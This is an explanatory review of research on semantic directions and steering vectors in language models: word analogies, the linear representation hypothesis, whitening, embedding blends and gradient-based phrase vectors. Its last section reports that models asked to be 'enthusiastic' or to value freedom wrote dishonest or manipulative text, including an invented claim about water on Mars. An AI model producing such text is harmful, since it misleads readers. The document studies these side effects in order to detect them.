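# Whether Semantic Directions in Language Model Embedding Spaces Compose into Controllable Prompt-Level Edits

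## What is a semantic direction, and when do directions compose into a prompt edit?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A semantic direction is a vector in this space along which a nameable property of meaning changes, such as kindness or formality. For example, moving a point along a kindness direction brings it closer to where kind sentences lie and further from cruel ones.

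Most people control a model through its prompt, the text they give it. Someone who wants a short, friendly answer might add "be concise and friendly." With semantic directions, they could instead find one vector for concise and one for friendly, and add both to the numbers inside the model. Applying separately found vectors together, with no further training, is called additive composition. Its appeal is finer control, since one can multiply each vector by 0.3 or 1.7, while a phrase is either in the prompt or not. Whether this can replace rewriting the prompt is an empirical question, and the answer depends a lot on where in the model the vectors are added.

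### From prompt to next word

Given the prompt "The old king was", the model splits it into four tokens and looks each one up in a table that has one row for every token in its vocabulary. Each row is a vector called a token embedding. These embeddings are fixed, so "king" gets the same vector in a text about chess as in a text about Norway.

The four vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, attention computes weights for every position over that position and the earlier ones, then blends in information from them in proportion to the weights. This is how the vector at "king" comes to reflect "old". A small network then processes each position separately. Both steps add their output to the vector already at that position, and this running total is called the residual stream. The vector for a token position at a given layer is called an activation. Unlike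 the token embedding, it depends on context.

For the next word, the model takes the final activation at "was" and compares it with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Writing h for the final activation and u for the output vectors,

P(next token is y) = exp(h · u_y) / Σ_z exp(h · u_z)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This formula, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities. The model draws a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

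There are three places to intervene:

- At the token embedding. One shifts the vector for "king" towards "queen" before it enters the first layer.
- At the activations. One adds a vector to the residual stream at some layer, at a single position or at all of them. A vector that serves this purpose is a steering vector.
- In the prompt itself. One inserts an extra vector between two tokens, matching no word in the vocabulary, and the layers process it as if it were a word. If someone has trained the vector to stand for an instruction, it is a steering token.

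A per-token edit changes the vector at one token position. A prompt-level edit is a change that has the same effect on the output as rewriting the whole prompt, for example by adding "be concise". Adding those words creates new positions that attention at all later positions can draw on in every layer. A per-token edit has to produce the same effect without those extra positions, and edits at several positions can interact.

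### King minus man plus woman

The idea that directions carry meaning became famous through word arithmetic. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) examined the word vectors in the lookup table of a recurrent network, an older type of language model. They found that the offset between two words was roughly constant across pairs in the same relation. For example, the step from "apple" to "apples" was about the same as the step from "car" to "cars". Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector very close to "queen". To solve each analogy, they computed the resulting vector and picked the word with the highest cosine similarity to it. Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors point the same way (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular). The method solved almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical analogies, such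 as "good is to better as rough is to what", with their largest vectors. Guessing would solve a small fraction of a percent.

Word2vec, a way to train such vectors with much less computation, made the arithmetic popular the same year. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, built a test of nearly 20,000 analogies to be solved with this arithmetic. They mention in a parenthesis that the search discards the question words, so the program cannot answer king − man + woman with "king", "man" or "woman".

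Analogy accuracy depends heavily on that exclusion. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed the question words as answers. The nearest word to the landing point was then the starting word in 93% of cases and the other word added in the sum in another 5%. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, ran the same comparison on widely used word2vec vectors, and accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.21. The answer was usually the starting word again, as in "man is to king as woman is to king".

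The reason is that the offset is often small compared with the distances between words, so adding it to "king" gives a vector still close to "king". If the program is not allowed to return "king", it returns a close neighbour, which may be the right answer for reasons unrelated to the offset. Linzen tested this with baselines. For plurals, ignoring the offset and returning the starting word's nearest neighbour scored 0.70, and moving in the opposite direction still scored 0.45. The offsets do contain some useful information, though. In one of his sets of vectors, the full method averaged 0.60 over all the categories, 0.36 more than the nearest-neighbour baseline, and it beat the baselines in every category. This suggests that the direction exists for many relations, but that a single step along it usually fails to turn one word into another.

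Early evidence on composition was similarly mixed. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) added whole word vectors together. The sum of "Vietnam" and "capital" was closest to "Hanoi", while the sum of "Russian" and "river" was closest to "Moscow", with "Volga River" second. They attribute the successes to the training objective, which makes a word's vector encode, on a logarithmic scale, which words tend to appear around it. Adding two vectors therefore corresponds to multiplying two probability distributions, so only words that are likely under both stay likely. Addition fails for "Air Canada", whose meaning doesn't combine those of "air" and "Canada", so they gave such phrases their own vectors. Addition also doesn't account for word order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same sum, so a plain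 sum of word vectors can't substitute for a prompt.

### The linear representation hypothesis

In current models, the same idea is called the linear representation hypothesis, roughly the claim that models represent high-level concepts as directions. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) identified three meanings of the hypothesis. The subspace meaning is that pairs of words differing only in the concept all differ by the same direction. The measurement meaning is that a linear formula can recover the concept's value from the model's vectors. The intervention meaning is that adding a vector changes the concept in the output and nothing else. Only intervention is directly about control, but they aimed to show that all three are connected.

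Park and colleagues start from counterfactual pairs, which are outputs that differ in one concept and agree in everything else, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot make both changes at once. They prove that if a direction meets their definition, adding more of it to the final activation steadily raises the probability of the target concept without changing the odds for any causally separable concept.

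They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. For 26 of 27 concepts, the word pairs lined up with a common direction far better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation from a thing to its part. They then edited the final activation for the prompt "Long live the". Without an edit, the most likely next word was "king". At an edit strength of 0.2, "queen" was most likely and "king" was fifth. At 0.3, "king" had dropped out of the top five.

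Calling two directions independent requires a notion of angle, but training doesn't determine which angles are right. The softmax depends only on dot products between activations and output vectors, so stretching all the output vectors along one axis and shrinking the activations along it by the same factor changes the angles but leaves every probability the same. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but stretching the first axis by 3 turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

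Park and colleagues therefore choose a measure of angle, which they call the causal inner product, under which causally separable concepts should be perpendicular. To estimate it, they rescale the space so that the output vectors of the whole vocabulary vary equally in all directions. This assumes that learning a random word is French gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. With this measure, most of their separable pairs were nearly perpendicular. Ordinary angles did somewhat worse, though better than they had expected.

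*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces. A cosine near zero between the "concise" and "friendly" directions is therefore weak evidence that the two edits won't interfere with each other.

The larger problem is that Park and colleagues prove their result only for the final activation, where nothing but the softmax remains. Additivity is close to automatic there, because adding a vector changes each token's score by a fixed amount, and adding two vectors changes it by the sum of those amounts. An edit at an earlier layer has to pass through the remaining layers, which are not linear, so the proof does not cover it. Yet in most of the experiments that Lee and colleagues survey, steering works best in the middle layers, around the 15th of 28 in one case,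 and nobody has a good explanation of why.

Some features are not single directions. Models encode the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, which takes two dimensions. How we name a feature also matters. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on Othello moves, where a linear formula could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but "my piece" from "your piece" with 99%. Someone looking only for a black-white direction would have concluded that there was none. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the strong claim that all features are neat, scalable directions is "almost certainly false" for transformers, though some features behave approximately that way over a useful range. Lee and colleagues would replace the general question with a separate one for each model, layer, feature and dataset,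 which seems right.

### The two formulas

Nearly all the work on steering rests on two lines of arithmetic. The first finds a direction by difference in means:

v = mean(with) − mean(without)

Collect the vectors of examples that have a property, average them, and subtract the average for examples that lack it. The second applies the direction:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the vector to edit and α (alpha) is the steering strength.

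Suppose vectors had two entries, the first tracking kindness and the second formality. (In a real model no entry comes with a label.) Two kind sentences have the vectors (4, 1) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 2). Two unkind ones have (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1). The difference in means is v = (3, 1). Now take a new sentence at h = (2, 4) and add v at strength 0.5:

h' = (2, 4) + 0.5 × (3, 1) = (3.5, 4.5)

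Kindness rises by 1.5, but formality also rises by 0.5, because the kind examples happened to be slightly more formal than the unkind ones and the average includes that accidental difference along with the intended one. This is a problem in practice. Park and colleagues tried to build pairs of prompts that differed in only one concept, found it difficult, and used pairs of single words instead.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes displacements, which are steps from one place to another, from the weights of a linear probe, a formula trained to detect a property. Word offsets and differences in means are displacements. Probe weights are a different kind of object, even though a computer stores them as a list of the same length. Turning one into the other requires a choice of geometry, the same choice that the causal inner product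 makes. So a vector that detects kindness well may be a poor one to add. A probe for French could even detect gender, if the French texts in its training data were mostly about men. The effect of adding a displacement also depends on its length, so an α of 2 produces steps of different sizes in two experiments unless their vectors are equally long.

We compose two edits by adding both vectors, so h' = h + αv + βw. Let w = (−1, 2) be a direction for formality, again slightly impure. With both strengths at 1, the sentence moves from (2, 4) to (4, 7). The vectors add in any order, but their effects on the output probabilities need not add. Suppose the choice between a kind word and an unkind one depends on the difference in their scores, and ignore all other words. If the difference is 0, the kind word has a probability of 0.50, and raising the difference by 1 brings it to 0.73. If the difference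 is already 3, the same increase only takes the probability from 0.95 to 0.98. An edit can therefore look weaker after another edit simply because we measure its effect in probability rather than in score difference.

### Five tests for a composed edit

For a sum of directions to do the work of a rewritten prompt, five things have to hold.

1. Each intended effect appears. If one adds vectors for concise and friendly, the text has to be both. The measurement belongs on the output, since the activation will have moved by the full sum whatever happens to the text.

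2. The size of the joint effect is predictable from the single edits. Imagine that the friendly vector alone raises a friendliness rating by 2 points and the concise vector alone lowers it by 0.5. The sum predicts a rise of 1.5. If the measured rise is 0.4, the missing 1.1 is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not predict. It is not enough that more α gives more effect. One has to know roughly how much more, on a scale fixed in advance.

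3. Other properties stay put. An answer that becomes friendly and also less accurate has failed. Prompts are not clean in this respect either, because "be concise" may well change the tone along with the length, so the fair comparison is with what the rewritten prompt does.

4. The text stays coherent. LLaMA-2 shows how this can go wrong even with a well-founded direction. For the prompt "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the gender edit at strength 0.2 made "her" the likeliest next word, and only at 0.3 did "woman" take over.

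5. The edit carries over to new prompts. A direction computed from one set of examples may describe that set and little else. Word vectors give a warning: Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a rival to word2vec, reached 75% on one analogy test and less than 30% on a larger one.

Improving performance on one test can worsen it on another. Raising α is an easy way to make a weak effect appear, but it also moves the activation further from those seen in training, which may make the output less coherent. A result that reports only the first test, at the best α for each prompt, is weak evidence of control.

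An edit that passes all five would match the effect of a rewritten prompt without giving the user a prompt to read. Users need one if they want to paste it into another model or check which instruction the model is following. The obvious way to get one is to replace each edited vector with the nearest token, but Linzen found that the word nearest the shifted point in his word vectors was nearly always the one he had started from. If token embeddings in larger models behave the same way, an edit could change the output and still translate back into the exact original prompt.

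## What happens when one word's embedding is moved along a semantic direction?

Analogy tests measure where a shifted vector lands among the other words. With a current language model, one can also put the shifted vector into a prompt in place of the original word's embedding and see how the answers change. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) does this along 28 directions. The answers change with the edit, but on several scales at once. For example, an edit that makes "winter" more beautiful also makes it more kind.

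### Twenty-eight directions built from opposites

Each direction comes from ten pairs of antonyms. For good–bad these would be pairs like "good" and "bad" or "great" and "awful". For every pair, Kozlowski and colleagues subtract one token embedding from the other, divide the difference by its length, and average the ten results:

d = (1/10) × Σ (a⁺ − a⁻) / ‖a⁺ − a⁻‖

Here a⁺ and a⁻ are the embeddings of the two antonyms, and the double bars denote a vector's length, or norm. This is a difference in means, except that the division gives every pair equal weight in the average. Only single-token words can be used, because a word split into several tokens has no row of its own in the embedding table.

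The directions were checked against a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated words on the same scales, with about 24 people for each combination of word and scale. In Gemma-3, a family of open models from Google, the cosine similarity between a word's embedding and the direction correlated with the word's average rating at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale, across 301 words. A word's position along a direction therefore accounts for 9% to 49% of the variation in average ratings. This is a meaningful relationship given that a token embedding ignores context, but on the weaker scales the direction leaves most of the variation unexplained.

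The directions also overlap. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, many pairs have a cosine similarity below 0.05, but many others lie between 0.1 and 0.3. People who rate something as soft also tend to rate it as kind, and two directions tend to be more similar when people's ratings on the two scales are more strongly correlated. The correlation between cosine similarity and rating correlation is 0.76.

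In the 1950s, psychologists found that ratings on dozens of such scales mostly reduce to three: good against bad, strong against weak, and active against passive. Kozlowski and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the models using principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which data vary most. Three components accounted for 40 to 55% of the variance in the words' positions on the 28 directions, compared with about 11% if the directions were independent. The 28 directions therefore give far fewer than 28 independent controls. The first component was again good against bad. The second was closer to vibrancy than to strength, with "plain" at one end and "spicy" at the other, and the third ran roughly from calm to fast.

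### Making "winter" more beautiful

Kozlowski and colleagues then give the models a version of the survey. In the prompt, a user asks whether "winter" goes more with "kind" or with "cruel". They also write the start of the model's reply, so that one of the two words should come next. They divide each word's probability by the sum of the two. For example, probabilities of 0.06 for "kind" and 0.02 for "cruel" give "winter" a kindness score of 0.75. They repeat this with all ten antonym pairs and in both orders, and average the scores.

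The researchers add a direction to the embedding of "winter", scaled to 0.35 times the length of that embedding, and then rescale the result to the original length. They also run each edit in reverse by subtracting the direction. They chose 0.35 because preliminary tests suggested that the output stayed coherent and the word kept its basic meaning. Since they change the row in the lookup table, the edit applies everywhere "winter" occurs in the prompt.

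Suppose that "winter" starts perpendicular to both the beautiful direction and the kind direction. The edit turns its vector by about 19 degrees. This raises its cosine similarity with the beautiful direction from 0 to 0.33, while the edited vector keeps a similarity of 0.94 with the original. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with each other, the edit also raises the similarity between "winter" and the kind direction from 0 to about 0.1. Some spillover at the input is therefore unavoidable, but it could in principle disappear or change sign as it passes through dozens of non-linear layers.

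Moving a word's embedding along one semantic direction can also change the model's answers about other directions. In Gemma models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the average off-target effect rose roughly in proportion to the cosine similarity between the two directions. In the smallest model, the most closely aligned pairs had average off-target effects of 10 percentage points, equivalent to calling "winter" kind 60% of the time instead of 50%. The effects were smaller but still clear in the two larger models. Llama and Qwen models showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

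Kozlowski and colleagues give no on-target figures, so it is unclear whether the 10-point side effect is modest or almost as large as the intended change. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) measured both effects in a follow-up, *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, using activations instead of token embeddings. They built 32 directions at a middle layer of two Llama models, with 3 and 70 billion parameters. They added each direction only at the positions of the rated word, at 0.33 times the length of the activation there. Off-target effects again followed cosine similarity. These effects were much smaller in the large model, but on-target effects were also smaller, by roughly a factor of ten. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore attribute the smaller spillover more to the large model's resistance to steering than to any independence of its features. The same may be true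 of the larger Gemma models, so their smaller spillover may not mean that edits to them are more precise.

Here too, the results depend on whether effects are measured in probabilities or scores. In a small Qwen model, many off-target effects appeared to be zero because the model was already almost certain of its answer. When Kozlowski and Boutyline compared scores instead, the cluster at zero disappeared. A forced choice between "kind" and "cruel" also ignores the probability of every other word, so an edit that wrecked the model's sentences could still produce a normal-looking result. Judging one word on a scale is also very different from changing the tone of a whole answer.

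Overlap is a separate problem from interaction, and it is milder in one respect because the effects of overlapping steps still add. Suppose again that kind and beautiful have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and ignore the final rescaling. A step of length 1 along beautiful moves the word by 1 on the beautiful scale and by 0.3 on the kind scale, and a step of length 1 along kind does the reverse. Together they move the word by 1.3 on both scales, which is exactly the sum of the separate effects. Someone who knows the cosine can also correct for the overlap. Subtracting 0.3 times the kind direction from the beautiful direction gives a step that leaves the word's position on the kind scale unchanged and moves it 9% less on the beautiful scale.

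Neither study combined edits, so we don't know whether the model's answers would follow this arithmetic. The correction also removes more of the direction with each additional property held fixed. Eventually, what remains may no longer mean "beautiful", which is roughly what the argument over whitening is about.

### The dispute over whitening

Whitening is a transformation that makes a set of vectors vary equally in all directions:

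x' = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which gives how much the vectors vary along each axis and how variation on one axis relates to variation on another. The transformation shrinks the axes along which the vectors vary a lot and stretches those along which they vary little.

In the stretched space from the earlier example, let the first axis, which has three times the spread of the second, be a general good–bad axis, and let (3, 1) be the direction for kind and (3, −1) the direction for beautiful. Whitening gives the two axes equal spread, so the directions become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. They were similar before whitening only because both had a large component along the good–bad axis.

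Park and colleagues obtain their causal inner product by whitening the output vectors. A thing can be both beautiful and cruel, so in their view moving a word towards "beautiful" should not change the odds of "kind" against "cruel", and any overlap between the raw vectors is an artifact of the coordinates.

Kozlowski and colleagues accept that whitening reduces off-target effects, but they think it damages the directions. When they whitened the token embeddings, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. They think this happened because people's judgments of kindness draw on a general sense of good and bad, so a direction without that shared part represents something narrower than kindness.

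A third possible explanation is that off-target effects are mostly random. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, so some directions have to overlap whether or not their meanings are related. The correlation of 0.76 with the human pattern counts against this explanation, at least for the scales in the survey, because random overlap would not be expected to reproduce human associations such as the one between soft and kind.

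Other recent work supports both sides. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) argues for whitening in tests of social bias in embeddings, on the grounds that cosine similarity reliably measures association only if the vectors vary equally in all directions. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) reports a drawback in encoders, models that turn a whole input into one vector. Whitening reduces the leading directions' share of the vector's norm from 66–69% to 9–27%, so the norm then mostly reflects directions along which the inputs barely differ. If token embeddings behave the same way, whitening gives a lot of weight to small differences that may not mean much.

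Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a fact about the model. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Park and colleagues treat two spaces as the same if they produce the same output probabilities. Under that rule, a raw angle between two directions has no meaning of its own, whereas Kozlowski and colleagues treat raw angles as data.

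The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Park and colleagues ask whether two properties can vary independently, while Kozlowski and colleagues ask whether they usually occur together. Both are plausibly true of kindness and beauty. The 20% drop shows that whitened directions describe human ratings less well, but not how well edits along them would work. Also, Park and colleagues justified whitening for output vectors, but Kozlowski and colleagues applied it to token embeddings. The intervention by Kozlowski and colleagues supports their position better than the drop does, because the raw angles predicted what the model did.

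A useful experiment would run the same edits with raw and whitened directions and compare both the intended effect and the spillover. Until then, the choice probably depends on the purpose. The raw direction is reasonable if the goal is to make a word friendlier, along with everything that usually accompanies friendliness. If the word should become friendlier while staying exactly as formal, a whitened or corrected direction seems better.

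### Separating meaning from spelling

Besides related meanings, overlap also comes from grammar, spelling and sound. To predict text, a model has to represent that "boat" is a singular noun, begins with a "b" and rhymes with "coat". Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, suspected that such information interferes with arithmetic on meanings, and looked for a way to filter it out of Llama-2-7b's activations.

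Their filter comes from the model's attention heads. Each layer runs many heads in parallel, and each copies some information from earlier positions to the current one. Two matrices determine what a head copies. The value matrix, V, compresses the vector at the earlier position into a much shorter one, and the output matrix, O, expands the result to full size. Multiplying any activation by O × V therefore extracts the part that this head would pass on.

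In earlier work, Feucht and colleagues had identified heads that copy the exact token, as when a model repeats a name letter by letter, and others that copy the meaning of a word. They now took the 80 strongest heads of the second kind and added up their matrices:

L = Σ O V

Multiplying an activation by L keeps mostly the information that the concept heads read. Computing the same sum over the 80 strongest token heads gives a filter for a word's written form.

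To test the filters, they ran each word through the model in a short context, such as "She travelled to Athens", and took the activation at its last token. They then computed Athens − Greece + China and checked whether Beijing was the nearest to the result of all the words in the task. Accuracy was 47% with raw activations and 80% with the concept filter. On capital cities, the filtered arithmetic did as well as the model does when given five solved examples in its prompt.

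The question words stayed in the pool of possible answers, so these scores weren't inflated by excluding them, as word2vec's were. But on some tasks that look easier, such as turning "look" into "looking", the nearest word was still often one of the question words.

The token filter helps when the spelling changes. For analogies like code is to coding as dance is to dancing, Feucht and colleagues report around 80% accuracy with the filter and around 30% with raw activations. Noun plurals work with either filter, but the corresponding verb forms ("search", "searches") work only with the token filter, possibly because verb agreement has little to do with meaning. As a control, they summed the matrices of all the attention heads, which did worse than the specialised filters on most tasks. Both kinds of information also occupy a limited number of dimensions, since keeping only the strongest 256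 of a filter's 4,096 dimensions left accuracy intact.

One of the failures is the relation "opposite." It cannot be a single direction, because the same step would have to lead from "possible" to "impossible" and from "impossible" back to "possible." A particular scale with two fixed ends, such as kind–cruel, can be a single direction, so Kozlowski and colleagues could build directions from antonyms as long as they kept each pair in the right order.

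The difference between two raw vectors probably includes things an edit isn't meant to change, such as word form. These filters seem a more promising way to clean up a direction than whitening, because they use the model's own weights to pick out a relevant part instead of treating all axes alike. But Feucht and colleagues only looked up the nearest neighbours of the resulting vectors and did not put them back into the model to change its output. They also worked with activations, where earlier layers have already processed the word, so it is unclear whether the lookup table separates as neatly.

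### Points between words

An edited embedding matches no row of the embedding table, so the model was never trained on it. Early exploration suggested that most such points mean very little. In *Mapping the semantic void*, Watkins examined GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 50,257 tokens and 4,096-dimensional embeddings. He had it complete the prompt "A typical definition of … is", filling the gap with vectors that belong to no token. Random points at a typical token's distance from the centre of the token embeddings mostly produced vague phrases such as "a person who is a member of a group".

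The space around tokens may also be uneven. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested the assumption that each token has a fairly flat and smooth neighbourhood, and rejected it. Moving different words by the same distance may therefore affect them differently.

Points on the line between two related words behave much better than random ones. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, blended the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas":

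x = (1 − t) × apples + t × bananas

Moving the embedding of "apples" toward that of "bananas" is an example of this edit, where the difference between the two embeddings is the direction and t is the strength. One experiment put the blended embedding into short questions for six open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. When asked whether the blend was red, Llama 3 shifted gradually from yes to no as t increased, but it answered yes throughout when asked whether the blend was a fruit. When told to repeat the word, the models never produced a third word, so they were not simply treating the blend as some other token.

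They also tested 50 pairs of objects, with four yes-or-no properties each, in 40 small steps. The switch between answers was sharper in some models than in others, and Llama 2 and Gemma 2 were among the sharpest. Smoothness alone proves little here, because a network built from continuous functions must change its output gradually if the steps are small enough.

More surprisingly, green was the most common colour given for the halfway fruit in Llama 3, Mistral and the first Gemma, and to some extent in Gemma 2. Marro and colleagues infer that these models represent a fruit in between that is neither red nor yellow. But green may just be the answer that suits both words, since apples and unripe bananas can both be green.

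Research on "soft thinking" provides contrary evidence. A reasoning model normally writes out its intermediate steps one token at a time. In soft thinking, it feeds itself a blend of the likely next tokens, with each embedding weighted by its probability. This was meant to let the model follow several lines of reasoning in parallel. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested this on almost a million steps of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, as it worked on competition mathematics. They compared the model's next prediction after the blend with its prediction after each of the two most likely tokens alone. The blend gave nearly the same prediction as the most likely token, and often a completely different one from the second most likely.

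That would be unsurprising if the strongest token had 95% of the weight, so Wu and colleagues also picked steps where the top two tokens led to different continuations and set the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 by hand. They then checked which words the activation favoured at each layer. The continuations of both tokens rose for the first two or three layers, after which the first token's kept rising and the second's fell. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) similarly reports that blended tokens become functionally identical to ordinary ones within this model's first few layers.

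Blending also lowered the accuracy of each of three reasoning models by 2 to 6 percentage points compared with ordinary sampling, averaged over eight benchmarks. Adding random noise to the blending weights, so that the leading token varied, raised all three slightly above ordinary sampling. Blending can therefore be useful, but without noise, a blend mostly acts like its most heavily weighted token.

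| | Marro and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they blended | Two related nouns, in all proportions | Likely next tokens, weighted by probability; in one test, two tokens at 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Where | One word in a short question | Steps in a long chain of reasoning |
| What they measured | The model's answer at each proportion | Similarity to the output of each token alone |
| Result | Gradual shifts, sometimes with a third answer in between | The strongest token dominates after a few layers |

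These results conflict less than they appear to. "Apples" and "bananas" fit the same slot in a sentence and share most of their properties, so the model can process a blend without resolving it to either one. Wu and colleagues, however, deliberately chose tokens that lead to different continuations, with no sensible middle. A gradual shift from yes to no would also appear if "apples" dominated up to somewhere near the midpoint and "bananas" dominated after it.

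Kozlowski and colleagues make the safer kind of edit, since "winter" remains by far the largest part of its edited vector and only its associations shift. Blending two different instructions at one position, such as "concise" and "friendly", looks riskier. None of these studies tried it, but if the soft-thinking result carries over, the model would mostly follow the instruction with more weight.

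## Can one vector stand in for a phrase added to the prompt?

Shifting the embedding of "winter" changes how a model rates winter, but adding "enthusiastic" to a prompt changes every sentence of the answer. For a vector to replace that word, a change at a single position would have to affect the whole output as the word does.

In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) estimated such changes for more than 200 phrases to find instructions with side effects that users wouldn't expect. Their method, the thesaurus error detector (TED), builds a thesaurus of phrases that affect a model in similar ways and checks it against people's expectations.

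### Turning "enthusiastic" into a vector

Take the prompt "write an article about cats" and the longer "write an enthusiastic article about cats". TED seeks a vector that one could add to one token's embedding in the short prompt to get the output of the long one. Finding it exactly would take a long search, so Jones and colleagues estimate it with a gradient:

v(w) = ∇ₑ log P(o_w | x)

Here x is the short prompt, e is the embedding of one of its tokens, and o_w is the text the model wrote when the prompt included the phrase w. Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the log-probability of o_w changes as the corresponding entry of e increases. If the embedding had two entries and the gradient were (2, −1), raising the first entry by 0.01 would make the enthusiastic text about 2% more likely, and raising the second by 0.01 would make it about 1% less likely.

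The full procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 100 ethical questions, such as why it is okay for a company to test its products on animals. The model under study answers them.
2. The model edits each answer to be more enthusiastic.
3. The researchers cut the instruction down to "Edit RESPONSE" and compute how likely the model would have been to write the same enthusiastic edit.
4. They take the gradient of that log-probability with respect to one token's embedding, and average it over the 100 questions.
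5. They do the same for every other phrase and compare the averages by cosine similarity.

The average matters because a single gradient also reflects the topic. For example, an enthusiastic defence of animal testing contains many words about animals, so the gradient points towards those words as well.

Jones and colleagues describe the token as the first one the user typed, and say that they chose it arbitrarily and expect others to work too. In the prompt printed in their appendix, however, it is the "Edit" in "Edit RESPONSE", which comes after the question and the answer. In either case, every later position can attend to the token, so changing it can in principle affect the whole output.

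The gradient reflects only how the enthusiastic edits differ from ordinary ones. If one computed it on edits that the model had sampled from "Edit RESPONSE" itself, it would average to zero. This is because the probabilities of all possible texts sum to 1, so a small change to the embedding that makes some of them more likely must make others less likely:

Σ P(o | x) ∇ log P(o | x) = Σ ∇P(o | x) = ∇1 = 0

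### Do similar vectors mean similar side effects?

If "enthusiastic" and "dishonest" have nearly the same vector, asking for enthusiasm should also make the text less honest. TED flags such a pair when people would not expect the side effect. Jones and colleagues got these expectations from either GPT-4 or human annotators. Three annotators judged each pair, and all three had to agree.

They then tested the flagged pairs on two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each of 100 prompts per pair, each model wrote one text with the phrase in its prompt and one without, and GPT-4 picked the more dishonest text. In the output-editing task, the model edited its answers to new ethical questions. In the inference-steering task, it wrote blog posts, memos and letters from scratch. As a baseline, they ignored the vectors and drew pairs at random from those with unexpected side effects.

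The table gives the share of pairs for which the predicted side effect appeared at least 90% of the time, with the baseline in brackets.

| | Expectations from GPT-4 | Expectations from people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, output editing | 23% (0%) | 57% (7%) |
| Llama 3, inference steering | 40% (7%) | 57% (10%) |
| Mistral, output editing | 31% (12%) | 23% (13%) |
| Mistral, inference steering | 52% (9%) | 40% (10%) |

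The paper's introduction gives the 23% figure for inference steering, but the results table and the discussion of it place it under output editing.

Asking Llama 3 for an "enthusiastic" text made the text more dishonest in 97 of 100 cases. In an article about the James Webb Space Telescope, for example, the enthusiastic version announced the discovery of water vapour on Mars as a possible sign of life. In the editing task, making answers more enthusiastic also made them more unpleasant 75% of the time. When Mistral edited answers to reflect the "value of freedom", a phrase from Anthropic's published list of principles for its Claude models, the answers became more manipulative 85% of the time.

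The inference-steering results are more impressive because the vectors came only from edits to answers to ethical questions, yet still predicted side effects in memos and blog posts. GPT-4 also seems to be an acceptable judge. On 200 comparisons that people also rated, it agreed with the majority 84% of the time, compared with 91% for individual annotators.

Some of the successes are less surprising than they sound. When GPT-4 supplied the expectations, one "unexpected" side effect was that asking for a playful edit made the text more whimsical. Human labels mostly avoid this problem, but most of the pairs they leave involve only a few instructions. In the editing task on Llama 3, 25 of the 30 flagged pairs that Jones and colleagues tested use the instruction "humorous", "quirky" or "imaginative". A judge will probably find a joke about prison labour more offensive, more obnoxious and more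 manipulative than a sober list of pros and cons. Part of TED's lead over the baseline may therefore come from picking instructions that change a text a lot, rather than from matching each one to its particular side effects. A stricter baseline would keep the same instructions and draw the side effects at random.

TED also tests for the opposite failure, where an instruction lacks an effect that people expect. The evidence for this is limited, since with human labels only two such pairs remained for Llama 3 in the editing task and three in inference steering.

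### What near-identical gradients have in common

Two vectors counted as similar if their cosine similarity was at least 0.93 in Mistral or 0.98 in Llama 3. These thresholds are far above the similarities between Kozlowski and colleagues' directions for related scales, such as soft and kind, which were mostly below 0.3. Jones and colleagues set the thresholds as high as they could without losing all the pairs, so many phrases must have nearly parallel gradients.

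Meaning alone doesn't easily explain this, since some of the pairs are near opposites. In Llama 3, "empathetic" and "disrespectful" passed the 0.98 threshold, yet empathetic edits were less disrespectful in 84 of 100 cases and more disrespectful in 6. "Brotherly" and "hateful" also passed, but brotherly edits were more hateful in only 2 cases.

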